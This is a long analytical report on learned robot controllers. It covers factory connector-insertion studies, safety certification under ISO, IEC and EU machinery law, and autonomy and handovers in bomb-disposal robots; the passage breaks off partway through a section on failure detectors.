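Factories have run hand-coded robots for decades, so a learned controller has to improve on a method that already works. In connector insertion, learned controllers have matched the success rates of good hand-coded methods and probably need less engineering for each new part. Recent factory reports are encouraging but leave out much of what a safety engineer would want to know. Safety approval depends more on what stops the robot when someone gets too close than on how the robot does its task.

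### Two vendors and nine learned controllers

Luo and colleagues hired two outside robotics vendors for comparison. The vendors used off-the-shelf force control with a spiral search, while the learned controllers were trained with human demonstrations and corrections. Both kinds of controller had to insert three connectors from the NIST test board: a waterproof plug, a USB plug and a many-pinned DSUB plug.

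The researchers tested all nine learned controllers, one for each combination of connector and sensors. Each was tested from varied starting positions, with the socket where it had been in training. They also tested the six controllers without cameras after moving the socket and turning it 45°. The table shows the failures.

| Sensors and socket position | Waterproof | USB | DSUB |
|---|---|---|---|
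| Gripper position and speed, as in training | 0 of 931 | 0 of 1,357 | 0 of 839 |
| Gripper position and speed, socket moved | 0 of 1,035 | 4 of 627 | 0 of 960 |
| Force added, as in training | 0 of 801 | 9 of 800 | 0 of 1,547 |
| Force added, socket moved | 0 of 662 | 10 of 649 | 0 of 645 |
| Force and camera added, as in training | 0 of 653 | 0 of 802 | 0 of 788 |

These rows add up to 23 failures in 13,096 trials, but Luo and colleagues report a total of 13,069 successes, which implies 27 failures. They don't explain the difference. The success rate is 99.8% either way.

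Luo and colleagues blame the USB failures mainly on a loose metal part inside the socket, which can move when the plug hits it hard. Oddly, the USB controller with a force sensor failed nine times in 800 trials, while the one without never failed in 1,357. Chance variation between trials is very unlikely to explain that difference, but chance variation in training could, since there was only one controller for each set of sensors.

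The controllers with cameras also had to insert plugs while a person moved the board by hand, which they had never done in training. They succeeded in over 95% of 50 trials. Most failures happened when the person shook the board quickly or moved it much further than in training.

The robot that plugged an HDMI cable into a moving socket was about as fast as a person. It averaged 1.09 seconds, while two people averaged 1.04 seconds over 33 attempts with the plug in their hands.

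Luo and colleagues give much less evidence for their comparison with the vendors. They compare only how far out of place the socket could be. They report that their controllers tolerated much larger errors than the vendors' systems, whose limit they give as 2 mm. They write in their abstract that they beat the vendors on speed and reliability, but they report neither a cycle time nor a success rate for the vendors' systems.

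### Is 2 mm really the limit?

Luo and colleagues also trained a controller to put a key into a household lock without using a camera. The key started 5 cm in front of the lock and off-center by a random amount, so the robot had to feel for the keyhole. The robot succeeded in 92 of 100 attempts when the key was up to 1 mm off-center in each direction, 88 of 100 at up to 3 mm and 87 of 100 at up to 5 mm. The controller learned to handle offsets of up to 5 mm only because the researchers increased the offset gradually during training.

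According to the paper, learning extended the search range from the vendors' 2 mm to 5 mm, which covers about six times the area. But the vendors' limit comes from connectors, not keys, and few factories would accept a robot that fails 13% of the time.

The 2 mm figure may be the largest error tested rather than the limit of the vendors' search. In *Benchmarking Off-The-Shelf Solutions to Robotic Assembly Tasks* (2021), Lian, Kelch and colleagues tested commercial methods on 12 parts from the same board. They never tested the spiral search beyond 2 mm, because they assumed that a cheap camera or fixture could locate a part at least that precisely. The vendors' tests may have had the same cap. Lian and Schaal worked on both studies, and the two papers describe the position-error test in almost the same words: the tester misplaces the target in steps of 0.5 mm and makes ten attempts at each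 position.

Even within 2 mm, the spiral search had weaknesses. Lian and colleagues compared it with a robot that moved to a preset position without sensing anything. The search succeeded at least sometimes from a wider range of errors, but with some connectors, including the waterproof and DSUB plugs, the range from which it always succeeded was narrower. A spiral can't correct a twisted plug, so plugs with sharp corners jammed. The DSUB pins could also catch on the socket while the plug was still out of line. The routine could not detect either problem and try again.

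Their best method used two 3D cameras, one to measure how the part sat in the gripper and one to find the hole. In 150 trials with each of the 12 parts, some with the board upright or under extra light, it failed four times, all with an RJ45 network plug whose translucent plastic left gaps in the camera's measurements. It succeeded in 1,796 of 1,800 trials, or 99.8%, the same rate as the learned controllers. The hole could be anywhere in the camera's view, an area of 22 by 33 mm. So hand-coded robots in general aren't limited to 2 mm, though searching by touch might be.

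| Method | Success | Average time per attempt | Set-up time per part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset position, no sensing | Depends on position error | 3.3 s | Under 0.5 hours |
| Spiral search | Depends on position error | 10.7 s | Over 5 hours |
| Two 3D cameras | 99.8% of 1,800 | 18.7 s | About 5 hours |
| Luo and colleagues' learned controllers | 99.8% of 13,096 | Not reported (limit of 10 s) | Not reported |

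The two success rates were measured with different parts, robots and position errors, so the match shows only that both approaches can work very well. Lian and colleagues also did not try to speed up their methods.

Conditions closer to a real factory caused new failures. When Lian and colleagues left cables attached to the connectors and rested the board on bean bags, the camera method succeeded in 197 of 200 attempts and took about 30 seconds per attempt. Sometimes the gripper closed on a piece of cable along with the plug, which caused errors in the camera's estimate of the plug's position. Luo and colleagues found a similar problem with their learned controllers, which used cameras and coped poorly with changes in lighting and background.

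### Engineering time for each new part

With the spiral search, Lian and colleagues typically got a first success within half an hour. Making the search reliable took more than five hours of trial and error. The repeated attempts also wore down the parts, which changed the task they were tuning for.

Whether five hours matters depends on how many products the factory will make. Spread over a million units, it adds 0.018 seconds per unit, but over 1,000 units it adds 18 seconds, which is longer than the insertion itself. Luo and colleagues argue that this kind of overhead keeps robots out of low-volume manufacturing altogether.

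They say that their own method needed only a new target position and a few new demonstrations for each new connector. They describe the vendors' work on each connector as "a fair amount of time and effort" but don't say how many hours either side worked. The only training time they report is for the HDMI task, which took 25 demonstrations and 12 hours on the robot, or 43 seconds of robot time per unit if spread over 1,000 units. Learning therefore probably saves engineers' time, but it can occupy a robot for longer than manual tuning.

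A learned controller may also save money on sensors. Lian and colleagues put the price of a suitable 3D camera at $10,000 to $15,000, while Luo and colleagues used an ordinary USB camera. Both studies used force sensors for some methods, at $5,000 to $10,000 each.

Plugging in a connector is only one step in building a product. Schempp, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) argue in *LABIT* that tests of single tasks are no longer adequate, and propose a benchmark in which robots build whole assemblies by placing, inserting, screwing and snapping parts together. Small failure rates add up over many steps. If each step succeeds 99.8% of the time and nothing corrects a failure, a product with 50 steps is assembled correctly about 90% of the time.

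### What factories have reported since

In November 2025, the Chinese robot maker AgiBot announced that it had deployed reinforcement learning on a pilot production line at the electronics manufacturer Longcheer. Jianlan Luo, who led the comparison with the vendors, is now AgiBot's chief scientist. AgiBot (2025) calls this the first use of real-world reinforcement learning in industrial robotics. The company says its robots learn a new skill in tens of minutes instead of weeks, adapt to small differences in the position and size of parts, and completed 100% of their tasks "over extended operation". It describes the conditions as "near-production".

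A longer public test followed in June 2026. *机器人连续6天工厂作业直播，作业成功率达99.99%！* (何, 2026), a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a six-day livestream in which several AgiBot G2 robots handled 17,625 units in just over 64 hours at the quality-inspection stage of a consumer electronics line.

| | Longcheer pilot line, 2025 | Livestream, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100% | 99.99% |
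| Number of units or trials | Not reported | 17,625 |
| Type of controller | Reinforcement learning | Not reported |
| Cycle time | Not reported | Not reported; one unit per 13 s on average |
| Human interventions | Not reported | Not reported |
| People kept apart from the robots | Not reported | Not reported |

If the 99.99% success rate is per unit, it means one or two failures. That is a much better record than most laboratory tests, and anyone could watch the robots. But it doesn't show how well learned controllers work, because the report doesn't say that the robots used them. The missing count of interventions matters just as much, because the reported rate would be the same if a worker freed a stuck robot once an hour and the company still counted those units as successes.

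Success rates in other kinds of work are lower. *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that garment factories are testing robots from the sewing-technology company Aitu. Aitu says the robots succeed at separating pieces of fabric 97% of the time, for one type of product and one type of fabric. Cloth is harder to handle than a rigid plug because it stretches and slips. More varied surroundings are harder still. According to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026), the robot maker Figure reports that its humanoids completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes.

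Many of the new humanoid robots still work behind barriers. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects them to work without barriers within 18 months, but warns that the safety standards for this are far from ready. He argues, reasonably, that a polished demonstration doesn't show how a robot handles the rare, confusing situations that determine whether it is safe around people. He also cites Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who argues that companies earn trust by showing how their robots learn from every unexpected situation and failure. Cass has a commercial interest in that view, because such learning requires data.

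### The task program and the safety functions

Neither 2021 study measured safety. Lian and colleagues put it outside their scope. Luo and colleagues left it off their list of requirements because a conventional force controller that yields when something pushes back can provide it in the last inch before contact. Such a controller protects the plug, and perhaps a finger next to it, but it doesn't keep the arm from hitting someone on the way to the socket.

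On a factory line, the task program is separate from the safety functions that protect people. The task program decides how to insert a plug, for example, while a safety function stops the arm when someone opens the gate in the fence. If the task program fails, the factory loses a unit or some time, but if the gate switch fails, someone may walk up to a moving arm.

This separation lets a factory use a large network that nobody can verify. Engineers assume that the network could command any movement the arm can make, then show that the fence, the gate switch and the stop circuit would still protect people. That argument still holds after the network is retrained, as long as the arm, its tool and its reach stay the same. The argument is harder to make when people work beside the robot, because the safety functions then have to limit its speed or force, much like the run-time guards that researchers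 have tested on laboratory arms.

The separation has limits even when the robot is behind a fence. A network could make the robot throw a heavy part over the fence, so engineers still have to consider what the task program could make the robot do with the objects it handles.

### How engineers certify conventional safety functions

ISO 10218, one of several international standards that cover this work, sets safety requirements for industrial robots. Its first part covers the robot itself, and its second part covers the finished installation, including tools, fences and other equipment. The 2025 revision added rules for people and robots sharing a workspace, which ISO had previously published in a separate document.

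IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four levels by how rarely they may fail. At the second level, a function that works continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers calculate the function's failure rate from those of its hardware, without calculating one for the software. They specify, write, review and test the software using prescribed methods, so that an assessor can trace each requirement to the code that meets it and the tests that check it.

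That approach suits a gate switch whose logic fits on a page, but not a network that recognizes people in camera images, because no line of code corresponds to "stop for a person crouching behind a pallet". Testing alone can't easily replace it. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that dangerous failures occur less than once per million hours would take about 3 million hours without one.

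In 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report with guidance on AI in safety systems. It groups AI by whether it performs a safety function, can affect one only indirectly, or is isolated so well that it can't affect one at all. A learned insertion controller in a well-designed fenced cell would belong in the last group. The report also classifies AI technology by whether existing safety standards can cover it fully, partly or not at all. It doesn't set requirements, but a follow-up project, TS 22440, is meant to supply them.

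ISO is developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that work on key safety standards lags behind the technology.

### Europe's rules for learned safety functions

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces the existing directive on 20 January 2027. It covers most machines sold in the EU, but not those built specially for temporary use in research laboratories or for the military or police.

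For most machines, the manufacturer checks that the design meets the safety requirements and declares that it does. No outside body has to approve it. For a list of higher-risk products, manufacturers may do this only if they follow official standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A third party must assess the products on a shorter list, which the European Parliament summarizes. Two of its six categories concern machine learning:

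- safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches"
- machines with such systems built in, where the systems perform safety functions and their makers haven't sold them separately

Conventional safety software is not on the shorter list, although it can be a safety component under the Regulation. A learned task program that performs no safety function isn't on the list either. The law therefore treats a network that inserts plugs very differently from one that decides whether to stop for a person.

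How the Regulation treats a particular safety network depends on the phrase "self-evolving behaviour", which it doesn't define. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, asks whether the phrase covers only systems that keep learning after installation or also those that finish learning beforehand. Most AI systems in use are of the second kind. The narrow reading fits everyday language, in which a network with fixed weights doesn't evolve, and it fits parts of the Regulation that refer to hazards emerging as behaviour changes during a machine's lifetime. But it would let a manufacturer approve its own camera-based person detector, even though freezing the weights doesn't make the detector's mistakes easier to foresee.

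| Robot design | What protects people | Who must assess the safety function |
|---|---|---|
| Learned task program behind a fence | Conventional gate switch and stop circuit | Usually the manufacturer |
| Learned task program near people | Conventional scanner and speed limit | Usually the manufacturer |
| As above, plus a network that can only add stops | Conventional scanner and speed limit | Probably the manufacturer, if the safety case doesn't rely on the network |
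| As above, but the network decides whether to stop | The network | A third party, if the network counts as self-evolving |

Every machine must meet the same general requirements, whoever assesses it. Errors in the control software must not create a hazard, and a robot that changes its own settings while learning must not be able to change them in a way that could create one. This limit matters for systems like AgiBot's, which learn on the factory floor. If the company sold one in the EU, it could let the robot refine how it inserts a plug, but not let it change how close it may come to a worker.

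Manufacturers must also pay particular attention to anything the machine holds that might fall. Zhang and colleagues' simulated arm drops a peg so that it can grasp it again. Dropping an 8 mm peg over a bench may not be a hazard, in which case the requirement doesn't apply. If the part were heavy, the manufacturer would probably have to prevent the drop.

Machines with self-evolving behavior have three further requirements for their control systems:

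1. They must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
2. They must allow the recording of data on safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer has to keep for a year.
3. People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

The first requirement is easy to enforce with a conventional limit on where the arm can go. A harder provision to meet is that, where relevant, such a machine must tell its operators "what it is going to do and why". A network could display its next planned movement, but its weights contain nothing that a worker would recognize as a reason.

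### The 2026 amendment

The EU's AI Act also has rules for high-risk AI, some of which would originally have applied directly to machines that use AI for safety. The EU changed this in July 2026 with Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its preamble cites a possible overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, and manufacturers' need for a simpler framework. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) concludes that the Machinery Regulation is now the main set of rules for AI that performs safety functions in machines.

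The European Commission still has to add the AI Act's protections to the Machinery Regulation. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, according to the text reproduced in IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards, and authorities will presume that they comply. The amendment affects how manufacturers assess machines with AI but creates no immediate new obligations for machinery as a whole (Northern Ireland Department for the Economy, 2026).

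Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years. They describe a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake for people but fails to recognize a colleague who steps out from behind boxes. Nothing warns the driver, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They argue that voluntary standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee, and they worry that lawmakers might narrow the definition of "safety component" so that such a braking system no longer counts as high-risk.

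The gap is real but smaller than "limbo" suggests. From January 2027, if the braking network counts as self-evolving, the forklift's maker will need a third-party assessment and the rule on recording safety decisions will apply. The AI Act's more detailed requirements, such as those on the quality of training data, will be missing until 2028. The same amendment also postponed the Act's high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products to August 2028, so machines won't get these requirements later than other products. If a frozen network doesn't count as self-evolving, however, the forklift's maker could avoid both the assessment and the recording rule, and Ståhl and Romani's complaint would be much stronger.

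### What the learned route costs

The Regulation doesn't set a price for third-party assessment. Assessment bodies set their own fees and must take the needs of smaller companies into account. The extra work is easier to compare than the fees.

For a conventional stop function, engineers can buy components with known failure rates, write a small amount of code and check it with established methods. For a learned one, they also have to justify their training data, show how often the network misses people in the conditions where the robot will work, and persuade an outside assessor that this evidence is enough, though no settled method exists for doing so.

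The manufacturer can choose among three routes. An assessor can examine one example of the design, and the company then checks its own production against that example. The assessor can instead approve the company's whole quality system, or inspect each machine individually. Individual inspection might suit a single custom installation but would be expensive for a product that sells in the thousands.

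Updates add to the cost of verification. Once an assessor has approved a design, the manufacturer has to report changes that could affect its safety. Retraining a person detector is clearly such a change, while retraining the task program of a fenced robot usually isn't. A company that wants to improve its learned controller every month therefore has a strong practical reason to keep learning out of the safety functions, even if a learned detector would cause fewer unnecessary stops.

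## How much of bomb disposal is left to the robot?

Bomb squads leave little to the robot. In explosive ordnance disposal (EOD), an operator at a distance watches through the robot's cameras, drives it, works its arm and makes the decisions about the device. The software mostly takes over small parts of the job that engineers understand well, such as folding the arm or righting the robot after it tips over. A factory can fence off a robot whose learned controller nobody can verify, because a mistake in the task usually only spoils a product. Bomb squads keep people away from their robots too, but a mistake in the task can still be a disaster because the object in the gripper may explode.

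### The operator's job

Most robots in the field have arms with only a few joints. *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators* (Pérez-D'Arpino, Khurshid and Shah, 2020) reports that operators move these joints one at a time with switches and joysticks while watching 2D camera images. *US Navy, Marines to get L3Harris robots for bomb disposal missions* (Fletcher, 2026) reports an order for 34 T7 robots, which have newer controls that vibrate to give the operator a sense of touch. The T7's maker, L3Harris (2025), has also fitted one with two arms, one for strength and one for dexterity, for jobs such as unzipping a backpack.

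Even with a new humanoid robot, a person still does the handwork. InternetUA's *Новий робот дозволяє саперам знешкоджувати вибухівку дистанційно* (2026) describes Roger, a robot from the start-up Minerva Humanoids. Its software handles balance, navigation and getting up after a fall, while the operator controls both arms through a virtual-reality headset. Minerva argues that a second arm would spare technicians the "long walk", which means putting on a protective suit and approaching a device that the robot couldn't deal with. The company planned its first commercial pilots for autumn 2026, so this benefit has yet to be shown.

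### Why the task suits learned control poorly

A learned controller needs many similar attempts, and bomb disposal offers few. AgiBot's factory robots handled 17,625 units in 64 hours. The British Army's explosives team attends thousands of call-outs a year, according to *New bomb disposal robots for the British Army*, and those involve different objects in different places.

Bomb makers can vary each device so that a method that worked before fails. They can therefore cause distribution shift on purpose, whereas in a factory it usually happens by accident. This makes a high success rate on earlier devices weak evidence about the next one.

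No one can undo a serious error in bomb disposal. A robot therefore can't learn from corrected failures on live devices, as Luo and colleagues' connector robot did on the bench. It has to practice on replicas or in simulation, which contain only the features their makers thought of. Bomb squads also have good reason to keep recordings of real jobs secret.

These problems are reasons to leave the decisions to a person. They don't favor hand-coded routines, because an engineer can't write the steps for a device that nobody has seen. Moving across floors, up stairs and through doors is easier to automate, because these vary much less from one job to the next.

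### Arm poses, stairs and doors

Preset arm poses are among the simplest functions to automate. A pose is a stored list of joint positions, so the method is entirely hand-coded. The operator picks a pose and has to check that the arm won't hit anything on the way. *Robots Roll Toward More Missions* (Boland) describes an upgrade for 248 of the US Navy's PackBot robots that let operators store their own poses. The upgrade, which included new cameras and other sensors, cost almost $8 million, or about $32,000 per robot.

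The upgrade also included a routine for turning the robot upright after a fall. This matters because people may put themselves in danger to recover a stranded robot. The Robot Report quotes an Army researcher's account of a soldier who got out of his vehicle to rescue an overturned robot.

Opening a door takes a longer sequence. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a hand-coded routine that Axelrod and Huang reported for a PackBot in 2015. The operator drives the robot to its starting position, enters the type of door and handle, and confirms that the software has found the handle. The robot then runs a fixed sequence for that type of door and handle. If a self-closing door opens toward the robot, the robot holds it with a flipper, a short movable track, while changing its grip. The robot took between 63 and 128 seconds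 to get through, depending on the door. The operator approves the plan only at the start, so if they enter the wrong type, the robot runs the wrong sequence.

Operators often still have to drive the robot on stairs, although legged robots need software to place their feet and keep their balance. On flatter ground, the operator may only have to choose a destination. With *EOD Robot Operator Assist*, from NREC at Carnegie Mellon University, the operator clicks on a target and the robot plans a route and drives there, though the operator can take control on the way. *Lessons from the Field* (2026) reports that commercial robots still lag well behind research robots in this kind of assistance.

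### Finding suspicious objects

Detection relies on learning because nobody can write down what every munition looks like in grass, mud or rubble. *Drones using AI to spot explosive dangers and help keep soldiers safe* describes a British trial, announced in April 2026 and led by the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). Small drones sent sensor data to Army operators, who used AI tools to locate and identify replica mines and other munitions.

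An operator who checks the software's alerts can reject false alarms but won't find the munitions it misses. Suppose a field has 10,000 patches and ten contain a mine. If the software detects 90% of the mines and raises a false alarm on 1% of the empty patches, it flags nine mines and about 100 empty patches. The operator can check all of these, but the tenth mine produces no alert. If the squad then treats the remaining ground as safe, it is in effect relying on the software alone.

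*Human-Machine Teaming*, an opinion article from the NATO-accredited center EOD COE, argues that people must keep the final decision so that they don't miss rare or worst-case devices. That works only if the operator can notice such a device without the software.

The Dstl trial also showed that developers could quickly retrain the AI models to recognize new threats, which is valuable against an opponent who keeps changing designs. But after each retraining, someone has to measure again how often the model misses threats.

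### Assisted grasping

Grasping is the most consequential of these functions because it requires the robot to touch the object. One approach uses conventional planning. In *Enabling Semi-Autonomous Manipulation on iRobot's PackBot*, Gwozdz, Henning and colleagues set out to let an operator choose an object that the software has recognized and have a planner work out how the arm should reach it.

Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues tested a partly learned system. Their two-armed robot had learned each task from human demonstrations, as a series of steps with geometric rules, such as where the hand should be relative to a handle. For each step, a conventional planner calculated a movement, and the operator watched an animation of it before approving or rejecting it. An operator who rejected a movement could instead position the robot's hands on the screen.

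Twelve experienced operators tried the system, six of whom knew bomb disposal, including three professional technicians. They moved a cylinder into a container, pulled a cylinder out of a box, and opened a cabinet to press a button inside. The researchers compared four ways of controlling the robot:

| Control method | Time | Unintended contact with the target object |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a scale model of the arms, with camera views | Fastest on average | More than with suggestions |
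| The same, with a 3D view added | Slower than without the 3D view | More than with suggestions |
| Positioning the hands on a screen | Slowest | More than with suggestions |
| Approving the robot's suggestions | Not significantly different from the scale model | Least |

Operators also reported the lowest workload with suggestions. Without suggestions, the bomb-disposal group was significantly slower on the screen than operators who had used similar software before, but the gap disappeared with suggestions.

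This is good evidence that suggestions can help skilled people. It doesn't show that the suggestions would help with an unfamiliar device, because the robot had already learned all three tasks and the objects were in the same positions in every trial. An animation shows where the arm will go, but not whether the object will catch, slip or break when touched.

### What recent trials demonstrated

Three recent events let bomb technicians see or use new equipment, but the official accounts contain almost no performance measurements. Two were British trials run by Dstl. ASDNews' *New Robots Lead the Way in Bomb Disposal Innovation* reprints the Ministry of Defence's account of the first. NSWC Indian Head Division (2026), a US Navy center for EOD technology, describes the third event, the National Robot Rodeo, a competition in New York State.

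| Event | Demonstrated | Figures given | Performance figures missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK robot trials, announced February 2025 | Robots opened doors autonomously, climbed stairs, and inspected and disabled mock devices; drones with AI looked for threats and people | Four days of trials | Success rates, operator interventions |
| UK drone trial, announced April 2026 | Operators found replica munitions with AI tools; developers retrained the models | Dozens of replicas, several weeks | Detection and false-alarm rates |
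| National Robot Rodeo, August 2026 | Teams used new equipment in realistic scenarios | 10 teams, 41 industry partners, over 85 pieces of equipment | Scores, success rates |

According to the ministry's account of the 2025 trials, the robots made delicate movements reliably, but the account doesn't include the number of attempts or whether door opening was hand-coded or learned. That difference affects how well anyone could predict a robot's behavior at an unfamiliar door.

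Technicians' opinions are still useful. Technicians at the 2025 trials praised the equipment and suggested changes, and feedback from the Rodeo influences what the US military buys. An experienced operator may notice an awkward control or a badly placed camera that wouldn't show up in a success rate. But a few days of trying equipment isn't enough to tell how often it fails.

Armed forces are already buying some of the hardware. Soldier, the British Army's magazine, identifies the robot dog in the 2025 trials as Boston Dynamics' Spot. Boston Dynamics says the Dutch defense ministry has ordered an initial 19 Spots for its EOD teams.

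### What the standard tests support

Buyers can get measurements from standard tests. NIST has led the development of more than 50 test methods for emergency robots, and the standards body ASTM International publishes them as it adopts them. According to NIST's *Ground Robot Tests*, over 250 bomb technicians have used the methods for ground robots.

Each test has inexpensive apparatus, a procedure and a score. In one driving test from NIST's *Maneuvering and Mobility Tests* (2021), the robot must drive the length of a 24 m line, keeping it underneath, and then drive around an obstacle. A repetition counts as a fault if the line shows beside the robot or anyone helps the operator. The dexterity tasks in NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (2021) include inserting, rotating and extracting objects.

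In the tests described in NIST's *Guide for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots*, the operator works out of sight and earshot of the apparatus and has to rely on the robot's sensors. For published results, the guide calls for an expert operator chosen by the developer, so those results show the best performance a buyer should expect. Bomb squads can run the same tests and express their operators' speed as a percentage of the expert's.

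The usual goal is to show 80% reliability with 80% confidence. A robot passes if it has no failures in 10 repetitions, one in 20, or three in 30. If its true success rate is exactly 80%, it has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of passing after 10 repetitions, and about a 20% chance of passing by the end of 30. It will therefore fail the test about four times in five, which is where the 80% confidence comes from.

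Sponsors can set a stricter goal, but testing it takes more repetitions. Ten successes in a row show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 26%. The chance of at least one failure also grows with the number of tasks in a job. If each of five independent tasks succeeds 80% of the time, all five succeed on the first attempt only 33% of the time. An operator can often retry opening a door, but may not get a second attempt at the device.

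The tests also allow up to three resets or minor repairs in 30 repetitions. NIST's guide includes an invented example in which a robot on stairs loses a track, flips over and drops a camera, but still passes with 27 successes. Near a suspected bomb, any of these faults could force someone to go in after the robot.

Developers may practice on the apparatus before a test, and NIST states that the tests are "not intended to surprise anybody". This is reasonable for comparing robots that people drive, but a network trained on the same apparatus might memorize it, as some models memorized object positions in simulated household tasks. To test a learned controller fairly, evaluators would also have to use layouts that its developer hadn't seen.

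### Working through a camera

NIST records the percentage of time the operator spends interacting with the robot as a rough measure of workload. This measure can leave out the effort of watching. NREC points out that operators must constantly look for anything unusual around the robot. Gwozdz and colleagues note that controlling a PackBot's arm takes a skilled operator's full attention, which may leave too little for the operator's own safety.

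Automation can reduce this load, but it also affects how much people trust the robot. *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (Pan, Eden and colleagues, 2024), a study of 24 people, found that the robot's level of autonomy influenced both perceived mental load and trust, with no clear interaction between the two. A system that makes the work feel easier may therefore still lead the operator to trust it too much or too little. An operator who has mostly been watching may also struggle to take over.

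Operators also struggle to judge depth, because in a single camera picture a 5 cm box half a meter away looks the same size as a 10 cm box a meter away. They may stop the gripper short or push it into the object. *New system seeks to upgrade explosive ordnance disposal robots, aid technicians* (Dunn, 2024) describes a cheap prototype that uses infrared sensors and LED lights to help operators judge distance, but gives no test results.

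More information doesn't necessarily help. In Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues' experiment, the 3D view slowed direct control without significantly improving accuracy. Operators found the view informative, but they had to adjust it while also moving the arm.

### When the radio link fails

A remotely operated robot needs a rule for what to do when it loses contact with its operator. The simplest rule is to stop. Stopping is sensible if the arm is touching something, but the robot may then stay out of reach until the link returns or somebody fetches it.

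Another option is to retrace the path, often called retro-traverse, which the PackBot upgrade included. *Autonomous behaviors for a remote vehicle*, a patent, describes the method:

1. As the robot drives, it stores a list of positions with the times at which it reached them.
2. When it loses contact, it drives to the most recent stored position, then to the one before.
3. It stops when it receives a control signal again.

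This routine is hand-coded and easy to predict, and it keeps the robot on ground it has already crossed. But a door may have closed behind it, or its position estimate may be wrong. A simpler version replays the operator's commands in reverse. A heading error of 2° puts the robot about a meter off course after 30 m, which is enough to miss a doorway. The robot also shouldn't retreat while gripping something it might drag along. A better rule would make it stop if the arm is in contact with an object and retrace its path otherwise.

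*When Good Comms Go Bad* describes other responses, such as heading for open space, higher ground or a teammate's last known position. These might restore contact sooner, but they can take the robot over ground nobody has checked. They also work by attraction, so a wall could trap the robot as it trapped the potential-field navigator.

In June 2011, NIST still listed its test method for how a robot behaves when it loses communication as a prototype. A squad buying a robot today should test that behavior with the arm folded, with an object in the gripper and on a staircase, because the right response may differ in each case.

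### Should a jammed robot continue alone?

The case for more autonomy is strongest in war. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) notes that most ground robots still need a constant link to their operator, which an enemy can jam. A fiber-optic cable is immune to jamming, but it limits the robot's range, and a blast or rough ground can cut it. If the robot can't work without a link, the squad may have to wait under fire or send a technician, whose loss would be much worse than a robot's.

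If a robot keeps working after losing contact with its operator, nobody can approve its actions. If jamming triggers this independent mode, an opponent can also choose when the robot is unsupervised. RAND describes the autonomy of current ground robots as mostly limited to specific tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions. Deciding what to do with an unfamiliar device would require far more autonomy.

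Autonomy is therefore much easier to justify for moving and looking than for touching. A robot that loses contact could finish mapping a building and return with the pictures, if its route keeps it clear of people and suspicious objects. InternetUA's *Американська компанія створила робота-сапера і він поміщається у рюкзак* (2026) describes a small robot, the TOM 50 RE, that can already map buildings autonomously and serve as a radio relay for teams deep inside them. A relay may restore a link blocked by walls, but not necessarily one that an enemy is jamming. If the link fails while the gripper is on a device, the robot should hold still unless the operator has already approved a specific way to withdraw.

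## When should a robot hand over to a person, and does it work?

A handover is the transfer of a task from robot to person while the task is under way. Factory lines need handovers because the robot usually works alone, and the person who has to step in may be busy with something else. A bomb-disposal operator watches the robot all the time and is already in control when something goes wrong. Handovers can let a person complete jobs that a robot can't finish. But they are too slow to prevent most accidents, and people get less practice at them as robots become more reliable.

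### The steps of a handover

| Step | Hand-coded insertion routine | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Notice trouble | A written time or force limit trips | A separate detector has to raise an alarm |
| Reach a state it can hold | Runs the exit written for that stage | Needs a separate routine that works from any position |
| Alert a person | Sends an error code | Sends the detector's alarm |
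| Convey the situation | "Search timed out, third attempt, depth 0 mm" | Camera images and a score |
| Transfer control | Stops sending commands before the person's controls go live | The same |
| Resume | The person picks a stage to restart from | Continues from the current readings |

A hand-coded routine can stop at a named step, but only for problems its engineers anticipated. The spiral search that Lian and colleagues tested couldn't detect a jammed plug. A network may have no named steps, and it keeps issuing commands whether or not they are working. Engineers can add a timer that alerts someone if the plug isn't seated after ten seconds, but the alert can't identify what went wrong and may come after the damage is done.

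A humanoid robot can't simply hold still in an emergency, so its emergency stop has to steer it into a stable pose. That may be impossible on a slippery floor or in a crowd. CMU Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* describes PRISM, a monitor trained in simulation that alerts an operator when the robot may be unable to stop safely. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026), a learned stopping controller succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 unfamiliar simulated starting states and failed from about 6,500.

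Resuming the robot's routine after a person intervenes also carries risks. In the simplified insertion routine from the model-checking example, the robot must zero its force sensor before it inserts the plug. If a person frees a jammed plug and restarts the routine at "insert", the sensor may no longer be zeroed, and the fault that the checker found can recur. Engineers can prevent this by including the person's intervention in the model.

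### How detectors notice failure

**Unusual inputs.** Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, compare the numbers in a network's last layer with those that its training data produced. For a single number x with a training average m and standard deviation s, the score is

((x − m)/s)²

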